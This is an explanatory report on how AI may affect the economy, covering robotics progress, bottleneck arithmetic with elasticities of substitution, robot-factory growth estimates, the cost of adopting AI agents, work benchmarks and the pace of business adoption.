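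Economists gave the retraining plan a 10 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Many participants thought governments would become more willing to act, especially on benefits and redistribution, if AI advanced quickly. But several economists worried that by then AI might be improving faster than people could retrain.

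## How much depends on whether AI has a body?

Forecasts of which workers AI will hurt depend heavily on assumptions about robots. Anthropic's extreme scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and in it electricians and cooks gain. But the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect manual trades to shrink if robots become capable. So a forecaster who is unsure about robots can't be sure whether AI will help or hurt some workers.

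### Why thinking came first

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Many people still expected the opposite, that machines would take over manual work before office work. Frey and Osborne, for example, rated restaurant cooks far easier to automate than programmers.

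Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are unaware of most of what their brains do when they see and move, so nobody can write down the rules for a machine to follow.

Training data is another reason. Chatbots learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of the forces and movements involved in fixing a sink. Robot companies have to create much of that record themselves, partly by having people operate robots by remote control. A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a chatbot's, because a wrong movement can break a dish.

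Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, and the examples they do discuss make it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when computers suddenly became good at it. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so robots' present limits are weak evidence about what they will be able to do in 2035.

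### What robots can learn to do

Factories have used strong and precise robotic arms for more than half a century, but engineers had to program every movement. Several companies now train one large model on many tasks and kinds of robot, much as others train chatbots on many kinds of text. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can combine skills it learned separately to use a kitchen appliance it has never seen.

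In one test, the model used a two-armed industrial robot to fold T-shirts, though it had no examples of that robot folding laundry. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on the same robot by remote control. People can also talk a robot through a new job step by step, then use those sessions to train it to do the job alone.

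Generalist's *GEN-1* reports an average success rate of 99 percent on simple physical tasks, compared with 64 percent for earlier models. The model needed only an hour of data from the robot for each task. Generalist announced the model in April 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). The company acknowledges that the model can't do every task.

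Even 99 percent reliability at each step may not be enough for a long job. A robot that reliable will finish a 20-step job without a mistake 82 percent of the time. At 80 percent reliability per step, it will do so about 1 percent of the time. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a form of memory that lets its robots carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes. This is progress, but robots still trail the best software agents, which often finish jobs that take a skilled person a day.

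### Robots on the road and in factories

Self-driving taxis show how long a working machine can take to come into wide use. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. That is about one ride a week for every 700 Americans.

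Waymo's safety record is very good. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

Yet on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

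A forecast based only on the average crash rate would have missed this. All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so if one misreads a roadblock, others may too, and a regulator has reason to stop the whole fleet. When a human driver makes the same mistake, the police deal only with that driver. Use of a physical AI system can therefore fall suddenly even while its overall safety record is better than people's.

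Other types of robot vary greatly in number and in how fast their production is growing. The table uses estimates from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time at recent pace | Common uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research, marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security |
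| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Car and electronics factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Military and civilian flying |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

Humanoid robots get the most attention, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists shipment counts for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of nearly 25,000, more than five times the figure a year earlier. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments at over 40,000, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

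Forecasts for the current year have been just as unstable. Chloe Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that by July Morgan Stanley had raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000. If the industry body's count is right, Chinese companies had already passed 28,000 by June.

Most humanoid robots don't yet replace workers. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, and over 60 percent of them went to entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data. Another 19 percent guided visitors or worked in shops, 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics (Yang, 2026, *Counterpoint: Global humanoid robot shipments up nearly 300% in first half of 2026*, DoNews). Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids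 in six months, while the world normally makes nearly 300,000 robotic arms in that time.

Price is becoming less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But low prices will matter only once the robots work reliably enough to save labour.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose AI becomes extremely good at thinking while physical work stays as it is. The effect on the whole economy depends on how easily cognitive work can replace physical work, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If that elasticity is 0.5, and the economy starts out spending equally on both kinds of work, total output is

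output = 1 / (0.5/*c* + 0.5/*p*)

where *c* is the amount of cognitive work, *p* is the amount of physical work, and both start at 1. Output then also starts at 1. If AI increases cognitive work tenfold, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. A hundredfold increase brings it to 1.98, and even an unlimited supply of cognitive work only doubles it. A building firm with an infinite number of architects still needs someone to lay the bricks.

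The doubling is a result of the two numbers chosen. If *s* is the share of spending that goes to cognitive work at the start and *e* is the elasticity, unlimited cognitive work multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>*e*/(1 − *e*)</sup>

as long as *e* is below 1. The table shows how much larger the economy could become.

| Elasticity | One-third cognitive | Half cognitive | Two-thirds cognitive |
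|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 27 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 changes the forecast more than any plausible disagreement about how capable AI will be, because at 0.5 most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Two people could agree about AI's abilities while one expects the economy to be 20 percent larger and the other expects it to be many times larger.

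Laboratories already face a version of this bottleneck. If a research project takes six months of reading and analysis followed by six months of experiments, making the reading and analysis ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 6.6. The lab becomes about 1.8 times as fast, as in the formula.

Codreanu and colleagues (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, September 2026) asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. On average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

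The survey suggests that discovery has not sped up as much as thinking has. Labs may still be testing more ideas than before, so a longer list of untested ideas doesn't mean that science has slowed down. AI might also make each experiment more useful by helping scientists choose which ones to run.

### Two estimates of the same third

Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* estimates the economic effect of AI that could do everything a person can do from home with a computer. Epoch used a language model to sort the tasks in American occupations and classed 34 percent of them as remote work. Fully automating that work would double GDP in the cautious case, which assumes an elasticity of substitution between remote and other work of 0.5, and increase it more than tenfold in the optimistic case, which assumes an elasticity of 10. Spread over a decade, those gains would mean annual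 growth of about 7 percent in the cautious case and more than 25 percent in the optimistic one.

The doubling is larger than you would expect from the table because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move into other jobs. If none of them did, the formula would give an economy about 1.5 times as large. Their move increases non-remote work by about a quarter, which brings the total to roughly 1.9 times.

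Epoch AI favours a high elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. In 2020 about a third of American workers began working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent, and much of that fall could be due to people leaving work altogether. If remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, one might expect GDP to have fallen much more.

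This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many office workers did the same tasks from home in 2020, so their experience may show only that those tasks never needed an office, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Farm workers, drivers and nurses kept going to work, so the pandemic didn't test whether more remote work can make up for a shortage of physical work. Epoch AI also cites studies of how easily employers replace less educated workers with graduates, but that divide doesn't match the one between physical and remote work, since some graduates, such as surgeons, do partly physical work.

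The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a much lower estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They call tasks that hold back the rest of the economy "weak links", and use an elasticity of 0.3. With that elasticity, unlimited output of all software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. Unlimited AI output of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth.

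They support this view with the history of automation since 1950. By their estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But better machines raised productivity mostly because firms kept using them for more tasks. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in TFP since then would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines.

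No official record shows which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as estimated, their figure for how much faster machines improve in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The history is suggestive, but it can't show that the elasticity will stay at 0.3 when firms redesign their work around AI.

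Their growth forecasts also depend on how quickly the weak links disappear. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the usual American rate, so it describes an extreme case rather than the present course.

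In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak about the work, cites a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent because they think automation will come sooner. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth would explode if machines took over every task, so the disagreement is largely about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

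### Which work stays scarce

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power. He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which people may value but can do without. Growing food, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are likely bottlenecks. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

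Restrepo shows why people could not keep earning more and more by specialising in the tasks hardest to automate. If only people did a bottleneck task, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until building machines to do it became profitable. Machines would therefore eventually take over all bottleneck work, and the tasks that only people still did would be ones that didn't limit growth.

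People could still earn a living. If the computing power needed to replace a worker cost $20 an hour, an employer might pay the worker up to that much. But pay would stop rising with the economy. If output grew a hundredfold while total pay stayed the same, labour's share of output would fall from, say, 60 percent to 0.6 percent.

Restrepo assumes, without showing, that machines can do physical work. He counts any necessary energy and equipment as part of computing power. If no amount of computing power could produce a robot that repairs old pipes, and the economy couldn't grow without such repairs, plumbers would remain scarce and their pay could keep rising. His result is about the long run and doesn't include an estimate of how many years or decades plumbers might have before machines can do their work.

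### Could AI build its own hands?

AI could help to increase the supply of physical work, so it may be wrong to assume that the supply is fixed. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages of this growth. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories in which robots build more robots, and eventually designs machines at the scale of molecules.

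In the first stage, AI could increase physical work without robots by guiding people through unfamiliar jobs. An office worker with a camera and an earpiece might install a heat pump by following an AI system's instructions. In the example with equal shares and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited cognitive work makes output equal to 2*p*, so a 10 percent increase in physical work, *p*, increases output by 10 percent. If half the office workers moved into manual jobs and did them as well as existing manual workers, output would triple instead of doubling.

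Davidson and Hadshar think this stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That seems optimistic. Good instructions may prevent mistakes and wasted trips, but they don't make a bricklayer's arms move ten times faster. Much of the gain would have to come from more machines and better organised work.

The most detailed calculation for robot factories is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what machines and buildings each industry has. Binder adds the robots and computers that would replace each industry's workers, then calculates how fast the industries together could produce copies of themselves.

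An automated economy could double its physical output about once a year without any new inventions. Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, as there would be no workers to run extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

The calculation depends on robots being cheap, but not extremely cheap. A $30,000 robot that does work worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* finds that if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as expected, output would still double in just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows for production methods better suited to robots and estimates that output would double in four to eight months.

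These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of automated heavy industry. Binder expects that if capable AI arrived tomorrow, total production would take several years to double the first time, because the world has few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

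Denain and Rivière asked how fast ordinary companies could make humanoids in those same early years. The main shortage would be precision gearboxes for the robots' joints. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them go to humanoids. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A robot working around the clock at a person's pace would do the work of about four full-time workers, so even 3 million robots would do the work of about 13 million people, less than 1 percent of the billions who do physical work. These estimates leave out robots building other robots, but such robots would matter most after the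 first few million.

One reader of Binder's series doubted that chipmakers could double their output every year, and another asked who would buy the products, since people don't need a new car every other day. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. Countries or companies might keep building to compete with one another, but that would be a political choice, which can't be predicted from the tables.

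Binder measures physical output and does not convert it to GDP, so his estimate is hard to compare with that of Jones and Tonetti, who ask about total economic output. An economy could double its output of steel, solar panels and robots every year while most people's lives improved much less.

They also treat the last human tasks differently. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow only about 3.6-fold under the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.3. Binder says it could grow 20-fold, because everyone who lost other work could move to the remaining task. Which estimate is closer depends partly on whether former accountants and drivers could do that task. This may be easy if the task is stacking shelves and very hard if it is surgery.

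The greatest uncertainty is whether AI that can do all remote work will also be able to run robots well. Binder argues that it will, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is plausible, but today's uneven progress is some reason for doubt. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

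### What is easier to forecast if robots lag

If physical work stays mostly human for another ten years, some forecasts become safer because growth would have a rough ceiling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between cognitive and physical work, and equal spending on each, even perfect AI would only double output, which is about 7 percent growth a year over a decade. Anyone expecting 30 percent annual growth throughout that decade would have to believe that cognitive work can replace physical work much more easily.

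The direction of pay changes would be clearer too, though their size is very uncertain. In the same example, a tenfold increase in cognitive work more than triples the value of an hour of physical work and lowers the price of a given piece of cognitive work by 97 percent. With an elasticity of 10, the value of physical work rises by only 18 percent and the price of cognitive work falls by 6 percent. This simple model leaves out land, machinery and unemployment, any of which could keep manual workers from receiving the whole gain.

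Forecasters would also have more warning. A company can release new software to millions of people in a day, but it has to order gearboxes, build factories and train staff before it can ship millions of robots. Someone forecasting warehouse jobs in 2030 can therefore track those orders in 2028. Similarly, if AI finds promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, the number of drugs entering trials will rise years before patients benefit.

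AI's harms might arrive sooner than its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links could delay the benefits but speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI system doesn't need a body to break into a bank's computers, and lacking one would do little to limit what it could persuade people to do.

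## When does it pay to use an AI system that can do the job?

Even for the many kinds of work that need no robot, a business may find it cheaper to use a person. Whether AI pays depends on the total cost of getting the job done, and the AI company's charge is often a small part of that. Forecasting where AI will spread therefore also requires forecasting the other costs.

### The cost condition

Using an AI system for a task pays when

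model cost + integration + checking + expected loss from errors < cost of the present method

*Integration* means connecting the system to a company's files and software and training the staff. Its cost is spread over all the tasks the system will do. The expected loss from errors is the chance of a mistake that nobody catches, multiplied by its cost. People make mistakes too, so the cost of the present method includes the expected loss from theirs.

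Suppose an insurer pays staff to read car-repair claims and decide what each customer should get. (All the figures here are invented.) Each claim takes half an hour, or $20 of staff time. Staff get 1 percent of claims wrong, and a wrong decision costs $300 on average, which adds $3 per claim and brings the total to $23.

An AI agent can do the same work for 50 cents a claim. Connecting it costs $24,000, or $2 a claim if the insurer handles 12,000 claims with it. But the agent gets 15 percent of claims wrong, so its mistakes cost 0.15 × $300, or $45 a claim, and the total is $47.50. The insurer could have someone check each decision, which would add $16 a claim because the checker must reread most of it. If checkers catch nine mistakes in ten and redo those claims at $20 each, the total is $25.70 a claim, which is still more than the total for a person.

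| Cost per claim (a person costs $23) | Agent alone | Agent with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $47.50 | $25.70 |
| The model becomes free | $47.00 | $25.20 |
| Errors fall from 15% to 5% | $17.50 | $20.90 |
| Checking falls from $16 to $4 | $47.50 | $13.70 |
| Errors and checking both fall | $17.50 | $8.90 |

Making the model free would change almost nothing here, but fewer errors or cheaper checking would make the agent the better choice. Checking might get cheaper if, for example, the agent marked the line of the claim where it found each figure.

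The cost of a wrong decision and the number of claims also matter. If a wrong decision cost $3,000, a person would cost $50 a claim, while the agent alone would cost $152.50 even with a 5 percent error rate. Adding the checker would reduce that to $34.40. An insurer with only 600 claims would pay $40 a claim for integration, so the agent would cost more than a person in every row of the table.

Buyers make the same calculation when they choose between models. In a review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the analyst firm Signal65 (2026) describes the model's higher price as the cost of avoiding the last seven failures in every hundred jobs. If the better model costs $1 more per job, avoiding those seven failures costs $100, so the model is worth buying when a failure costs more than about $14.

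### Vision tasks that weren't worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and four colleagues, is the best-known attempt to apply the cost condition to a whole economy. They found that, of the pay for tasks that computer vision could do in American businesses, only 23 percent was for tasks worth automating at the prices of the time. Acemoglu used this share in his ten-year forecast.

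Svanberg and her colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients, so a camera that spotted spoiled food could save at most about $14,000 a year. Building and maintaining such a system would have cost far more. They calculated that even if costs halved every year, it would take until 2026 for machines to be cheaper than workers at half of the vision tasks.

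Much of the expense came from training a separate system for each task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates these costs for more than 420 job tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by how many judgements it involves and how many categories each judgement has. A system that helps a zoologist identify animals might make only one judgement, but with 500 species to choose from.

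General models can now recognise many things without special training. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens Claude Fable 5.2 reads. Tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides text and images. If a photograph takes up 1,500 tokens, the bakery could use the model to check 100 photographs a day for about $440 a year.

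The bakery would still struggle to actually save $14,000, because the saving is three-tenths of one job, spread over five people a few minutes at a time, and somebody would have to take the photographs. The 23 percent estimate is probably too low now, because the largest cost in it has fallen so much, but cheaper models don't make all the other exposed tasks worth automating.

### Falling prices, rising bills

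The cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to an estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

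The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Prices also fall faster for mathematics than for games.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also finds that the cost of running the best available models on these tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models tend to do much more work on each question. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had the same price per token as its predecessor but used 30 to 60 percent more tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), it used about 160 million tokens on 220 office tasks, which made it the most expensive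 model the firm had tested on them. At $25 per million tokens, that is at most about $18 a task.

The price of last year's AI abilities is falling fast while the newest ones stay expensive, so a forecaster has to know which abilities a job needs. Mowshowitz thinks that Fable 5.2 is no better than the less powerful Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) go further and say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

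Some of the fall in prices might not last. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies are losing money, so investors pay part of each customer's bill. If investors have been paying half of the true cost all along, ending the subsidy would double prices once, but a 13-fold yearly decline would offset that in a little over three months. Another reader, Mira, made what seems a more important objection. Prices based on test scores cover only the AI's thinking. A business also pays for retries and for the person who approves the result, and that "price of trust" probably falls much more slowly.

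### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real commissions from the freelancing platform Upwork. The projects include redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advert for a tree-care company and drawing a floor plan from a scan. The median of the 240 projects took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

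In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. In the newest scores from Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 20.83 percent, a difference of one project. That is very fast improvement, but the best agent still fails on almost four projects in five.

A failed attempt also costs money. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects with a spending limit of $150 each, up from $30 in the original tests. If the agent had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. Most attempts stayed under the limit, so the real cost was lower, but this calculation leaves out the time a client would spend sorting the good results from the bad.

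AI isn't yet a reliable substitute for that client. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

The results also make it harder to guess which projects AI will take over next. In programming, AI tends to fail more often on jobs that take people longer, but there was no such pattern across the freelance projects. Current models can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

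### Professional tasks and the cost of checking

AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to supply typical tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. In the original tests, the best model matched or beat the professional on 47.6 percent of the tasks. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent by December 2025.

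The latest ratings come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. A nine-point lead on this kind of scale means winning about 51 percent of direct comparisons. These ratings rank the models against one another, so they don't show how often a model's work is as good as a person's.

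Models did the original tasks 90 to 300 times faster than experts, but once an expert had to review the work, the process was only 1.2 to 1.6 times faster and cheaper, according to a summary by the newsletter AI Fire. The gain is so small because the expert has to review every result and redo the task when the result isn't good enough. Suppose the AI works instantly and for free, and reviewing a result takes a quarter of the time the expert would need to do the task. If half of the results are good enough, the process takes 0.25 + 0.5, or three-quarters, of the original time, which makes it 1.33 times as fast. If 71 percent are good enough, it is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if all of them were good enough, it would be only four times as fast, because the expert would still review everything.

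The scores of 71 percent on GDPval and 21 percent on freelance projects probably differ because many GDPval tasks end in a document or spreadsheet, while many of the freelance projects require design software. Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a very high score would not mean that AI could replace the worker, because the tasks are too self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the client wants and which of three conflicting files is current.

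Epoch AI tried to include more of this by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average in October 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

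Programming is the clearest case where the condition already holds, because automatic tests can do a lot of the checking. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 three attempts at each of 21 tasks on web applications. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 attempts, typically in about five minutes. The total cost was $75, or $1.29 per solution, which is about the cost of a minute of a programmer's time.

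### Why cheap AI can still spread slowly

Even when the possible saving is large, a company may have to reorganise its work to get it. The economic historian Paul David described the classic case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put a large one where the steam engine had been and kept the shaft and belts, which saved them little.

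The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

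If a company uses AI to draft contracts in minutes but its lawyers still approve them at a weekly meeting, the contracts have to wait for that meeting. To gain more from the AI, the company would have to change who may approve what, which takes managers' time. Such changes are the uncounted investment behind the J-curve described earlier. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would make American TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

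Falling prices can even be a reason to wait. If the insurer expects its $24,000 integration to cost $6,000 next year, and would save only $10,000 by starting now, it is $8,000 better off waiting.

Liability adds to the expected loss from errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was a few hundred dollars, but a hospital or engineering firm held liable for an AI system's error could owe millions.

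Regulation can make the price of an AI system irrelevant. Illinois, for example, banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, so a clinic there can't use an AI therapist even if it is free. Customers may also insist on dealing with a person. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later it was recruiting people again, because its chief executive thought that service had suffered and that customers should always be able to reach a person.

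### How many businesses use AI?

About a quarter of American businesses now use AI, up from 18 percent in late 2025. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 percent, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it every day.

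The Gallup figure is higher partly because Gallup counts workers rather than businesses. A corner shop and a large bank each count as one business in the Census figures, though the bank has thousands of employees who might use AI. Workers also use chatbots their employers never bought.

Neither survey measures how much AI helps. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Use is therefore spreading faster than measurable gains. This could be because many companies have adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it, or because AI isn't useful enough yet. These surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations.

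### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity but think its effects will take decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from capability to societal effect into four stages: new methods, products built with them, early use, and the gradual adaptation of institutions and habits.

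Fast progress in the first stage doesn't speed up the others much, because they depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it took up 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

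*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a technology's effects on society come from complicated interactions with people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, questions its account of how fast AI will change the economy. Critics think the comparison with electricity is misleading because electricity needed wires and generators, whereas AI companies can deliver a new model overnight to phones and computers that people already own.

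Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help to install itself. Much of the integration work is programming, which agents already do cheaply. If an agent cut the insurer's integration cost from $24,000 to $1,200, a firm with just 600 claims would pay $2 a claim for integration. An agent can also read a company's manuals, convert its old records and answer employees' questions about the new system. AI becomes cheaper to adopt as it improves, so companies may not need the decades that factories took to adopt electric motors.

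This reply is convincing about software but much less so about everything else. An agent can't grant itself a medical licence, accept liability or persuade two departments to merge. It seems reasonable to expect AI to spread quickly where integration is the main obstacle and slowly where law or trust is. Businesses have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electric motors, but judging by the McKinsey figures, most of them haven't yet changed much.

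### When computing power is scarce

People might keep a job that AI does better if the computers it would run on are worth more for other work. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI needs an hour on a powerful computer to do bookkeeping that a person would do for $40, and that a chip designer would pay $500 for the same hour. The computer's owner will sell the hour to the designer, and the bookkeeper keeps the work. The economist Noah Smith popularised this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). It applies comparative advantage, as does Simon's point that it makes sense to leave some work to people.

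Computing power is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing quickly too. The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The price of older AI abilities has kept falling despite the shortage, so scarcity mainly protects people whose work can be done only by the models that need the most computing power.

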